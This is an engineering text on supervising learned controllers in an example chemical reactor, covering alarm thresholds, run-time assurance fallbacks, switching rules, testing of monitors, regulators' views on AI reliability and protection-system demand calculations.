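If a chemical reactor operates continuously, engineers could treat each day as a run. A 5 per cent limit on false alarms would then allow about 18 a year. To limit them to one a year, engineers would need at least 364 healthy days for calibration, and summer days may not be exchangeable with winter ones.

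### Choosing a threshold

When engineers can describe a fault in advance, they can set the alarm threshold by working backwards from the time available to respond and the number of alarms operators can handle. For example, simulations might show that a stuck coolant valve shifts a monitored residual by at least 0.4 °C almost at once and becomes dangerous after 30 minutes.

1. Subtract the time needed to respond from the time before harm. If operators take 10 minutes to confirm the fault and the fallback takes 5 to have an effect, 15 minutes remain for detection.
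2. Decide how many false alarms operators can investigate, and divide them among the tests. One a week across 600 tests allows each test one in 600 weeks.
3. For several sizes of shift, calculate the CUSUM limit that gives this run length and the delay that results. Use a delay that the test will rarely exceed, since about half of all detections take longer than a typical one.
4. Choose the smallest shift that the test can find in time, and confirm that the fault produces a shift at least that large.
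5. Run the test on healthy records from the plant, with their real correlations, and raise the limit if it gives too many alarms.

For one independent reading a minute and noise of 0.2 °C, the third step gives these approximate figures:

| Shift to be found | Alarm limit | Average delay | Delay in 19 cases out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 °C | 13.8 | 28 minutes | Up to 47 minutes |
| 0.3 °C | 14.0 | 13 minutes | Up to 22 minutes |
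| 0.4 °C | 14.0 | 8 minutes | Up to 13 minutes |

Only the last row fits within 15 minutes. At 0.3 °C, too many detections would come late, even though the average looks acceptable. Tolerating ten times as many false alarms would save only about a minute in the last row. If the valve fault produced a smaller shift, engineers would therefore do better to find a less noisy signal or make the response automatic.

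For slow sensor drift, the limit on false alarms can be much stricter, and probably has to be if staff are to take the alarms seriously. The NRC reported in 2006 that fewer than 5 per cent of the instruments that technicians calibrated by hand needed any correction. If 15 of the plant's 300 sensors drift over 18 months, one false alarm a week adds 78 false alarms to the 15 real ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. Cutting false alarms to one every five weeks would make about half the alarms real. For a drift of 0.2 °C, it would lengthen the average detection delay from 28 to 31 minutes.

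## Deciding what happens after an alarm

When a monitor raises an alarm, the plant can alert the operator, hold the last value, use a substitute estimate, hand over to a conventional controller, or shut down.

Telling the operator disturbs production least. It suits advisory models and problems that grow slowly, such as a transmitter that drifts by 0.05 °C a month. It may be too slow if the temperature is already climbing.

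Holding the last estimate covers short gaps, such as a lost flow reading. Suppose a change of feed will eventually lower the concentration by 5 points, with a time constant of 20 minutes. The held estimate will be wrong by about 0.5 points after 2 minutes and by 3.2 points after 20. The software should also hold the valve still. Otherwise, if the held estimate is slightly above target, a controller with an integral term will keep opening the valve, because moving the valve doesn't change the estimate.

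The same control scheme can keep running if a substitute estimate replaces the learned model's output. For the reactor, engineers could estimate the concentration from the heat the coolant carries away, which shows roughly how much feed is reacting. This estimate is cruder than the learned model's, but the physics behind it still holds outside the training data. It would not detect the ageing catalyst described earlier, because the catalyst's side reaction gives off the same heat.

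Switching to a conventional controller means giving up the concentration target, so product quality may suffer. But a PID controller needs only a temperature reading and a working valve to hold the reactor at 80 °C.

Shutting down is right when the fallback cannot work either, for example because the coolant valve is stuck. But unnecessary shutdowns also cause harm, and stopping everything at once can be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots, gives the example of a robot bearing a load. Similarly, a reactor full of unreacted feed still needs coolant after the feed stops.

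Software or staff often have to respond before anyone knows the cause, and a wrong diagnosis can make things worse. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, describes a ship's system that mistakes an iceberg for floating debris and speeds up. A safer rule is to choose a first response that is acceptable for every likely cause. The robot survey recommends giving each monitored condition a set response, a deadline and a responsible person. For the reactor, the responses might be:

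| Alarm | First response | If the alarm persists |
|---|---|---|
| Flow reading missing | Hold the estimate and the valve | PID controller after 2 minutes |
| Transmitter A disagrees with B and C | Use the middle value and tell the operator | Technician checks A within a week |
| Laboratory error above 1 point | Tell the operator and take another sample | PID controller |
| Inputs outside the validated range | PID controller at once | Operator reduces the feed |
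| Temperature still rising under the PID controller | Operator stops the feed and keeps the coolant flowing | Protection system trips at 95 °C |

### Run-time assurance

Aviation engineers use the term run-time assurance for a design in which a simple, trusted monitor can take control from a complex component. *GURU* (2026) traces this design to the Simplex architecture, in which a verified controller backs up a more capable but unverified one.

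The unverified component can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

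The standards body ASTM sets out the design in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Applied to the reactor, the design would work as follows.

1. An input manager checks the sensor readings for consistency, so that bad data do not reach the monitor.
2. A safety monitor compares the behaviour of the plant, the learned controller or both with set thresholds.
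3. If a threshold is crossed, the monitor selects a recovery function, here the PID controller.
4. A switch passes only the PID controller's commands to the coolant valve.
5. The monitor keeps checking, and may later return control to the learned controller.

The learned controller does not have to meet the usual standards for safety software, but the other parts do. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that these parts need the level of assurance that the learned controller's job would normally require. This lets engineers update the learned controller with less recertification. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers using this method still need some confidence in the learned controller.

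Nagarajan and colleagues also require every operating point to have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, engineers must add it or forbid operation there. In the reactor, the PID controller will often take over at 86 °C or with high feed and low coolant, so engineers have to test it in conditions where the learned model has not been validated.

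The fallback also needs to differ enough from the learned controller that a single fault is unlikely to affect both. If both use the temperature reading from transmitter A, and A has drifted, switching to the fallback does not correct the error. Shared software poses a similar risk. *GURU* cites operating experience from nuclear plants in which the main common-cause concern with digital controls was a software fault present in every identical copy.

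### Switching in time

A plant can be within all its limits when it is already too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot stop in time. They therefore distinguish the states within the limits from the smaller set from which the controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. The monitor has to switch while the plant is still in the smaller set.

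For the reactor, this depends on a time budget:

time needed = detection delay + switching time + plant response

The plant response is the time from the fallback's first action until the temperature stops rising. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), which compares the standard's two editions, shows that the 2017 edition divided the delay more finely and listed processing sensor data and starting the recovery separately. That edition also distinguished a hard limit, which the system must never cross, from a soft limit set early enough to allow for all the delays.

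If the reactor passes 85 °C while warming at 0.5 °C per minute, it will reach the 95 °C trip limit in 20 minutes. A check on the 85 °C limit takes about 3 minutes if the sensor lags by one minute and the software waits for three one-minute readings in a row. The cumulative-sum test detects a 0.4 °C shift within 13 minutes in 19 cases out of 20. An automatic switch takes 1 minute, including valve travel, while an operator needs 10 minutes to confirm the fault. The plant takes 5 minutes to respond, during which the temperature is assumed to keep rising at the same rate.

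| Detection and switching | Time needed | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Limit check, automatic switch | 3 + 1 + 5 = 9 minutes | 89.5 °C |
| Limit check, operator confirms | 3 + 10 + 5 = 18 minutes | 94 °C |
| Cumulative-sum test, automatic switch | 13 + 1 + 5 = 19 minutes | 94.5 °C |
| Cumulative-sum test, operator confirms | 13 + 10 + 5 = 28 minutes | Trip after 20 minutes |

In the two middle rows, the reactor avoids a trip by a degree or less. Both would probably fail in practice, because the reaction speeds up as the reactor warms. Suppose that at 85 °C the reaction alone would heat the vessel by 2 °C per minute, and cooling removes 1.5 °C of that. If the reaction rate doubles every 10 °C and the coolant flow stays the same, the reactor reaches 95 °C in about 9.4 minutes. Only the first row fits within that time, with less than half a minute to spare.

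A fixed soft limit can therefore be too late. With a 1 °C buffer and 9 minutes needed, the monitor's limit must be at or below

94 − 9 × (warming rate in °C per minute)

The monitor has to act by 89.5 °C if the reactor warms at 0.5 °C per minute, and by 85 °C, the top of the validated range, if it warms at 1 °C per minute. If the reactor warms any faster, the monitor has to act before the temperature leaves that range.

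A plant's control system can usually decide quickly enough whether to switch to a fallback. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a switching system on a mobile robot steered by a learned controller. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. They found it harder to calculate the set of states from which the fallback can recover. If engineers overestimate this set, the system switches too late, and if they underestimate it, the system switches unnecessarily and the plant loses much of the benefit of the learned controller.

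### Switching without a jolt

While a PID controller is idle, its integral term keeps adding up an error that the controller cannot correct. If the controller then takes over with that total, the valve may jump to a very different position.

Control engineers prevent this by making the idle PID controller track the valve's actual position. Suppose the valve is 40 per cent open and the reactor is 5 °C above its set point. With a gain of 5 per cent per °C, the proportional term contributes 25 per cent, so the software sets the integral term to the remaining 15 per cent. When the PID controller takes over from the learned controller, its output starts at 40 per cent and the valve does not jump.

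The smooth start is slow. If the integral term then opens the valve by 5 percentage points a minute, the valve takes 8 minutes to reach 80 per cent, which is longer than the time allowed for the whole plant response. In an urgent case, the fallback should move the valve to a preset opening within a minute, even if this causes some jolt. It should also reduce the feed, because extra cooling alone slows the reaction and lets unreacted feed build up.

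Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as the plant approaches a limit. Jäger and colleagues note that this produces smoother commands than a hard switch but is difficult to prove safe, because the two controllers can counteract each other. If the learned controller's command is to open the valve to 20 per cent and the PID controller's is 80, an equal blend gives 50, which matches neither command. Blending also leaves an untrusted model with some influence over the valve. A ramp that starts from the last valve position avoids this because it doesn't use the model's later commands.

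### Switching back

If the monitor switches controllers at 85 °C and returns control as soon as the reading falls below 85 °C, noise alone can make the controllers alternate rapidly. This is called chattering, and it wears out valves. With the reactor at exactly 85 °C, each one-minute reading has an even chance of being above the limit, so control would switch between them about 30 times an hour.

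The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning to the learned controller stricter than the condition for leaving it. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) defines separate rules for switching in each direction. Many designs also require a minimum time between switches. For example, the reactor might return to the learned controller only after 30 minutes below 83 °C, and only if every other condition in the written range is also met.

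Such a rule stops fast chattering but not a slower cycle. Suppose that at a feed of 60 kg/min the learned controller can reach its concentration target only above 85 °C. It lets the reactor warm, and the monitor switches control to the PID controller, which cools the reactor to 80 °C. Half an hour later every condition looks normal, so the learned controller takes over and warms the reactor again.

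To break this cycle, someone has to find the cause. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard treated repeated recoveries in one flight as a possible sign that the complex component was malfunctioning. It also allowed recoveries after which control never returns to that component. A reasonable rule for the reactor is to permit one automatic return a day. After a second switch, the PID controller keeps control until an engineer has reviewed the records. During that time, the learned controller can run disconnected from the valve so the engineer can compare its commands with the PID controller's.

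### A learned controller at the PUR-1 reactor

Another way to contain a learned controller is to limit what it can move. Idaho National Laboratory's press release *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (13 July 2026) describes how a team in Idaho adjusted the power of PUR-1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The team began with an ordinary digital control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The system corrected small power fluctuations without anyone on site moving a control rod by hand. The reactor's own safety controls could override the system throughout.

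*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers that separate outside commands from the reactor's main controls. PUR-1 has three control rods under its own digital control system, which sends data out through a one-way link. Outside commands go only to a separate test rig in the reactor pool. The rig moves an auxiliary rod containing indium foil, which has a small effect on the nuclear reaction. A faulty command can therefore disturb the reactor but has no path to the main rods or the safety system.

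The demonstration is good evidence that a learned controller can act on a working reactor while separate equipment limits its authority. It is weaker evidence about switching control away from the model, because the laboratory reports no case where the safety controls had to overrule it. A small rod also limits how fast a mistake develops more than how large it becomes, because even a slight excess of reactivity can keep raising the power until something corrects it.

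The laboratory reports no test with a drifting sensor either. If a neutron detector slowly drifted until it read 2 per cent too low, a controller that held the reading steady would raise the true power by about 2 per cent. The layers would not detect this, and a protection channel that used the same detector would also trip late. Drift is a realistic concern at PUR-1, since Theos and colleagues list it among the causes of irregular data there.

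A related Purdue project comes closer to answering this question. Slides by Chatzidakis (2026) describe a semi-autonomous system that forecasts each possible action's result, rules out any action that would break a safety constraint, and picks the best of the rest. The tests added noise and a small bias to the sensor readings. The bias resembles the result of drift, but a sudden offset is easier to detect than one that builds up over months.

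### Losing the model during an accident

Most training data come from normal operation, so a learned model is most likely to leave its validated range during an accident. That is also when operators most want estimates of what they cannot measure, so the monitor has to withhold the model's estimates when they would be most useful. In the simulated reactor accidents, LADDR rejected far more of the correct predictions in the severe cases than in the milder ones.

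Valiaveedu argues that engineers should treat an AI failure as dependent on other failures. Suppose an accident occurs once in 100 years and the model is unavailable 1 per cent of the time. If the two were independent, the plant would face an accident without the model once in 10,000 years. If the model is outside its range in 80 per cent of accidents, this would happen once in 125 years.

Valiaveedu proposes a "Guardian Angel", a parallel deterministic system, such as a reactor protection system or emergency diesel generators, that takes over as the risk rises. The learned model can then be optimised for normal operation while traditional equipment handles safety. Valiaveedu also wants training data to include rare events. Simulated accidents could provide these examples, but the wider range would then be only as reliable as the simulator. For the example reactor, it seems safest to write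 the emergency procedures as if the learned model did not exist.

### Operators who mostly watch

Such procedures depend on people who can carry them out. Bye expects operators to move from manual work to monitoring and review, and asks whether they will still be able to step in after a long time without acting, and whether a generation that has only ever monitored will have the skill at all. He offers no data on either question.

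Operators who rarely run the plant by hand may still manage simple actions, such as opening a coolant valve, but their skill at diagnosing faults may fade more. Working out whether transmitter A, the catalyst or the valve is at fault is much harder, and operators may get little practice at it if software usually makes the diagnosis.

This was a small study of pilots, so it can only suggest what might happen in a control room. But the skills that suffered are the ones a reactor operator would need after an alarm. An operator can easily open a coolant valve, but it is much harder to work out whether transmitter A, the catalyst or the valve is at fault.

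The time budget suggests that software should make the urgent switch and the operator should then decide what to do next. The ASTM standard allows a person to serve as the recovery function, but in the reactor this works only if detection is fast and the warming stays slow. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a learned autopilot whose first backup is an automatic recovery function and whose second is the pilot.

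The operator also needs a proper handover. The robot survey lists the information to include as the present state, the hazard, the task under way, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left. For the reactor, the display might show that the temperature is 86 °C and rising by 0.5 °C per minute, that the PID controller is controlling the valve, that the operator can cut the feed, and that a trip is at most 18 minutes away. The display should state plainly whether the operator or the software is in control, because otherwise each may leave the problem to the other.

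Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", keeping operators alert by having a language model give them good and bad advice in random order. That might work in a training simulator, but in a live control room it would teach staff to distrust real warnings. A simpler measure is to run the reactor on its PID controller for one planned shift a month while the operators diagnose practice faults on a simulator. This maintains their skills and regularly tests whether the PID fallback still works.

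## Testing the monitor and estimating how often it fails

A plant can test its fallback by running on it for a shift. Testing the monitor is harder because real departures from the validated range are rare and engineers cannot safely cause most of them, so they have to create artificial ones. Before the test, they also have to agree on what counts as a miss. For the example reactor, this might be any event in which the model's estimate is wrong by more than 2 points and the monitor raises no alarm within 15 minutes. Engineers should also fix the alarm thresholds before the test, since tuning them on the test events makes any monitor look better than it is.

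### Injected faults, withheld events and old records

Fault injection means altering recorded or simulated signals in a known way. Engineers add a constant offset or a slow drift to one sensor's readings, freeze them, delay them or make them noisier. They know when the fault began and how large it was, so they can measure how far the sensor had drifted when the alarm went off, and how often the monitor flagged a healthy sensor instead.

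Altered recordings can be misleading when the model controls the plant. Suppose engineers subtract a growing error from transmitter A's readings in a recording of the reactor at 80 °C, until they are 6 °C too low. The altered readings fall to 74 °C, below the validated range, so even a simple limit check raises an alarm. In the real reactor, the controller would let the vessel warm until transmitter A again read about 80 °C, and the same check would not raise an alarm. This test needs a simulator in which the controller reacts to the false reading.

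To test a monitor on unfamiliar events, engineers withhold a whole type of event, such as every start-up, from the data they use to build the model, fit the monitor and set its thresholds. Removing records at random is not enough, because nearly identical records of the same start-up remain in the data. Engineers should repeat the test for each type of event and report the results separately. SCOPE, for example, rejected 81 per cent of unfamiliar accidents on average but failed almost completely on boron dilution.

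Replaying old plant data in time order is the best way to count false alarms, because the records contain real noise, maintenance work and seasonal changes. It is a weaker test for misses, because a year of records may contain only one or two real departures, and nobody knows whether the model was right between laboratory samples. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), adds that testing on a held-back part of a data set cannot reveal a flaw that runs through the whole set. For example, if transmitter A read 1.5 °C too low all year, the test records contain the same error.

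### What a monitor adds and what it costs

A monitor that rejects everything never misses an error, so a test must also count the correct outputs that the monitor rejects. Dario and colleagues use three measures, each a share of all inputs. The safety gain is the share on which the model was wrong and the monitor rejected its output. The residual hazard is the share on which the model was wrong and the monitor accepted its output. The availability cost is the share on which the model was right but the monitor rejected its output.

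They applied these measures to a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, drew its outline too inaccurately or marked a runway that was not there. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images.

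The researchers built one monitor of each kind in their classification. The operating-conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the intended approach path. The input monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and number of edges, and rejected values that were extreme compared with those of the training images. The model monitor compared the network's internal values with those from its correct detections in training. The last column below is calculated from their results.

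| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Accepted images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions and model | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

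Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three kinds complement one another, which is fair, since their separate safety gains add up to 12.7 per cent and their joint gain was 9.7 per cent. But the monitors also rejected 41 per cent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have given a safety gain of 8.2 per cent. Most of the reduction in hazard therefore came from using the network less often. The network was only slightly more likely to be right about an image that passed all three monitors than about one chosen at random, and adding the input monitor to the other two did not improve its accuracy on the images that passed.

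The researchers conclude that the monitors still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use. Engineers who test a plant monitor should also compare it with random rejection, because a monitor that can barely pick out errors can still produce a safety gain that looks impressive.

In a second experiment, the researchers damaged the same test images with brightness changes, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The aircraft's position data were unchanged, so the operating-conditions monitor could not detect the damage. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images. The input monitor rejected every image, while the model monitor caught only about 6 per cent of the errors.

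The input monitor did much worse with frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. At medium strength, the blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 39 per cent, but the monitor rejected 19 per cent of the images, the same share as for undamaged images. Its four measurements apparently changed very little. A test that used only noise would have made this monitor look perfect. The faults injected to test a plant's monitor should include some that leave its measurements almost unchanged, such as a slow drift if the monitor looks for sudden jumps.

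### How little a clean test proves

Suppose a monitor detects every event in a test. Its true miss rate may still be well above zero. If the miss rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a miss is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For small *p*, the expression is close to e^(−*np*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is about 3/*n*.

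| Independent trials, no misses | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Time to collect them at two real events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 15 years |
| 300 | 1% | 150 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 15,000 years |

One miss in 300 trials raises the limit from 1 to 1.6 per cent, and engineers would then need about 470 trials to support a limit of 1 per cent. The last column shows why plants have to rely on simulated and injected events for anything more precise than a rough estimate.

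Some industries accept a rough figure. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a proposal to use learned models to find defects in X-ray images of welds. The target is the current industry standard, which is to detect 90 per cent of the defects that need action, with 95 per cent confidence. A model could meet it by finding 29 out of 29 independent defects, or 45 out of 46. Even this many defects can be hard to collect for a test, because good manufacturing produces few.

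The limit also applies only to events like those in the test. If a monitor detects all 300 injected drifts of 2 °C, its miss rate for drifts of 0.5 °C is still unknown. If real departures are harder to detect than the test events, the true miss rate can be far above 3/*n*.

### Near-copies do not count as separate trials

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent, but successive readings from one event are not. If a coolant valve sticks for an hour and the monitor checks the reactor every minute, the test produces 60 results. They all depend on the same valve, feed rate and weather, so a monitor that misses the fault in one minute will probably miss it in the next.

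Dario and colleagues kept all the images of a runway together when they divided their data for training and validation, because images of the same runway are too alike. This similarity also matters when counting trials in a test. If a monitor had missed nothing on their 2,212 test images, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.14 per cent with each image counted as a trial, but about 4 per cent with each of the 79 runways counted as one.

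Statisticians often estimate the number of independent trials as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *n* is the total number of results, *m* is the number from each event and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same event. Twenty valve faults with 60 readings each give 1,200 results. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are worth about 39 independent trials. After a test without misses, the data contain no information about *ρ*, so it is safest to count 20 trials. The upper limit is then 14 per cent instead of 0.25 per cent.

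Simulators make this mistake easy, since an engineer can run a thousand versions of one fault overnight by varying the starting temperature slightly. LADDR's severe accidents, for example, were all versions of one kind of pump failure. Such runs can show how reliably a monitor detects that fault. For a claim about types of fault that nobody has thought of, the sample size is the number of types withheld. If five types are withheld and the monitor detects them all, the upper limit on the share of types it misses is 45 per cent, assuming the five are a fair sample of the types still to come.

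Retraining a model can invalidate all the earlier test evidence. Adelard expects any change to the training data, or even the order of that data, to require complete revalidation, while ONR expects plants to assess which changes need a full repeat. Adelard's stricter view seems right for the monitor's miss rate whenever the model itself changes, because the retrained model makes different errors and the old trials measured how well the monitor caught the old model's errors. If engineers change only an alarm threshold, they can recalculate the results from the stored scores, but they need new events to confirm a threshold chosen this way.

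### When the model and the monitor fail together

Engineers can estimate the rate of undetected errors by multiplying the model's error rate by the share of those errors that the monitor misses. If the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time and the monitor misses 10 per cent of its errors, errors go undetected 0.2 per cent of the time. This estimate is correct only if the 10 per cent was measured on cases in which this model was wrong. A monitor can do well on faults in general and badly on the ones that mislead the model, because the monitor and the model often share data or sensors.

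A novelty monitor built from the model's training records treats any sensor error in them as normal. Shared sensors have a similar effect. Suppose a monitor misses 1 per cent of events when its inputs are sound, but transmitter A, which also supplies the model, has drifted badly in 5 per cent of events, and the monitor misses all of those. Its overall miss rate is then

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

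or about 6 per cent. A test with perfect sensors would report 1 per cent, however many trials it included. Engineers should therefore inject each fault where the transmitter's signal enters the control system, so that it reaches every piece of software that uses the signal.

Adelard concludes that plants should not rely heavily on monitors to detect errors caused by unfamiliar inputs, partly because a monitor built from the training data is open to the same doubts as the model. The report also advises against treating a model's confidence values as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations.

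In their 2023 report *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, ONR and the Environment Agency suggest making the monitor different from the model. Their options include a separately developed AI system, a digital twin (a simulation that runs alongside the plant), voting among several models, and conventional equipment. For the reactor, a heat-balance calculation that uses the coolant thermometers would share neither training data nor transmitter A with the model. The regulators acknowledge that such arrangements can be hard to add to an existing plant.

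### How regulators treat the missing number

Risk calculations for plants need a failure probability for every part. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's ONR and the US NRC state in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method yet exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance. They suggest that reliability may have to come from the surrounding design, such as fixed limits on the AI's outputs and independent systems that deal with its failures. They group uses of AI by how independently it acts and how serious its failure would be, but don't attach numbers to the groups.

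ONR and the Environment Agency had already proposed a way to proceed without an estimated failure probability. Where failure could have significant consequences, the plant's owner should set the AI component's failure probability to 1, at least until better methods are available. The rest of the plant then has to be safe even if the AI fails.

This rule treats a model with years of good results the same as an untested one, so owners gain little from testing. It could also make a useful monitor appear to have no value in the risk assessment. But nobody has to defend an estimate of 1 per cent that may be based on 300 near-copies of one event. For a part that protects a plant from a serious accident, that advantage seems to outweigh the drawbacks.

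British work in 2026 kept to this approach but was more open to using AI. Adelard does not expect AI components to match the demonstrated reliability of conventional ones. It says an owner could instead argue that the plant can tolerate the failure, that other equipment or people prevent the harm, or that the AI removes a larger risk than it adds. ONR reports early signs that a suitable overall design may be enough to show adequate safety in some applications. It suggests strict controls at first, which operators can relax as they learn how often the AI raises false alarms and how often it misses what it should detect.

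One of ONR's cases shows how this can work with a mediocre model. Nuclear sites want to use image recognition to pick out particular items of radioactive waste, and current models find about 80 per cent of these items. The existing manual process has never sent an item to the wrong place, and the owners want to keep that record, so a separate gamma detector with no AI checks the radioactivity of the items the model identifies. ONR and its partners found no fundamental conflict with existing regulation in either case they examined, though neither these findings nor the 2023 advice is a formal regulatory position.

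The most relevant international exercise is RegLab, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project behind the hypothetical monitoring tool mentioned earlier. Its first cycle ran from August to October 2025 and covered topics including early detection of drift or failure across a nuclear facility (OECD NEA, 2025). Nuclear News reported when the results came out in April 2026 that participants had developed a mock safety case for the tool, a kind of monitor that looks for anomalies in live plant data.

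According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants wanted AI systems to justify their outputs in a measurable, auditable form, but agreed that explanations alone are not enough where safety is at stake. They regarded defence in depth (several independent layers of protection) as the foundation. They also asked for working groups on standards for testing AI, the practical limits of its use and managing the remaining risk. Regulators or technical bodies from seven countries supported the project, so its call for testing standards is good evidence that the 2024 gap had not closed.

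### Feeding a monitor's result into a risk calculation

Arshadizadeh and colleagues tried to include the failure of a learned model in a risk calculation that updates while the system runs. They combined SafeML with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that feed into it. When new information arrives about some variables, the software recalculates the probabilities of the rest.

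In a simulated line of vehicles, a learned model reads speed-limit signs. SafeML compares each image with training images of the sign the model identified, and flags the image if the difference is too great to be due to chance. The network combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensors. It gives a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the critical state, the vehicle should switch to a simpler controller.

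Without SafeML, the network gave "critical ML failure" a probability of about 4 per cent whether or not the model had misclassified the sign. If the model had set the speed limit too high and the vehicle was driving below that limit, "fully safe" was the most likely state. When SafeML flagged an image, the probability of "critical ML failure" rose to between 42 and 54 per cent, making it the most likely state even at normal speed and distance. The researchers list eight flagged images, two of which the model had classified correctly. They consider such false alarms acceptable because the fallback is safe, and they acknowledge that SafeML sometimes misses errors.

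This is a sensible way to choose a response, but the 54 per cent depends on probabilities built into the network, which the experiment did not check against how often the model was wrong. It is therefore not a measured failure rate. The network gave the same figure for a sign that the model had read correctly as for several that it had misread.

Such a check needs error rates from a test of the monitor. Suppose a model is wrong on 200 of 10,000 predictions, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. It flags 180 wrong predictions and 490 right ones, so a flagged prediction has a 27 per cent chance of being wrong, and an unflagged one has a 0.2 per cent chance. If the 90 per cent comes from a small test, the network's output is no more certain than that test. The method therefore doesn't remove the regulators' objection, though it would be useful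 if a plant had reliable error rates.

### Demands on the reactor's protection system

In the example reactor, a missed departure matters most if it leads to a demand, an event in which the protection system has to trip the reactor. Suppose the model leaves its validated range twice a year, and half of the cases that the monitor misses would need the trip. Then

demands per year = 2 × miss rate × 0.5

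With a miss rate of 10 per cent, the protection system faces 0.1 demands a year, or one every ten years. If the owner takes no credit for the monitor, the miss rate is 100 per cent and the protection system faces one demand a year. This tenfold difference can change how many sensors the protection system needs.

The lower figure assumes that the fallback works whenever the monitor raises an alarm. If the PID controller fails to stop 5 per cent of the 1.8 detected departures a year, and each failure needs the trip, the total nearly doubles, rising by 0.09 to 0.19 demands a year. Cutting the monitor's miss rate from 10 to 1 per cent would then reduce the total only to 0.11, because most of the remaining demands would come from fallback failures.

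False alarms can cause demands too. At one false alarm a week, the controllers switch unnecessarily 52 times a year. If one switch in 500 upsets the reactor badly enough to need a trip, that adds another 0.1 demands a year, as many as the missed departures cause. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe a similar side effect of a tool that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The tool has no direct role in safety, but if poor maintenance makes the turbine stop more often, the reactor also trips more often.

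The figure of two departures a year needs checking as carefully as the miss rate. It will be too low if staff count only the departures that the monitor reports. Two reported departures a year would mean 2.2 real ones if the monitor catches 90 per cent, and four if it catches half. Staff can look for missed departures in laboratory results and shift logs. Chance also affects the count, and six departures in three years are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.9 a year, at 95 per cent confidence.

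One demand a year is the better figure for designing the protection system, at least when the monitor is itself a learned model. The 10 per cent figure is still useful for comparing two monitors or deciding whether one is worth installing. An error in those decisions wastes money, but the same error in designing the protection system could leave the reactor without enough protection.

The owner can reasonably claim some credit for simple checks. A rule that switches to the PID controller when the feed exceeds 60 kg/min contains nothing learned from data, so engineers can estimate its reliability by the methods they use for other control equipment. If such rules cover 60 per cent of departures and fail 1 per cent of the time, and the owner takes no credit for the learned monitor in the other 40 per cent, the protection system faces

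2 × 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.41 demands a year

The 1 per cent has to include the chance that the flow meter has drifted and the chance of a fault in the software that applies the rule.

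## Calculating whether another sensor makes the plant safer

With more temperature sensors, the reactor's protection system will miss fewer demands. But each extra sensor can send a false signal, and an unnecessary shutdown has its own dangers, such as a mistake during the restart. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can compare the two effects by expressing both as harmful events per year.

### A fault tree and an event tree

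A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works back to the failures that could cause it. At an OR gate, any one input is enough to cause the event above it, while an AND gate requires all of them. Engineers add the input probabilities at an OR gate if those probabilities are small, and multiply them at an AND gate if the failures are independent.

The protection system has two temperature sensors of its own, P1 and P2, and either can trip the reactor at 95 °C. A logic unit receives their signals and closes the feed valve. Each part has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when needed. The figures for the logic unit and valve are invented.

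| Event | Gate and inputs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No trip at 95 °C | OR: the sensors, the logic unit or the valve fails | 0.0046 |
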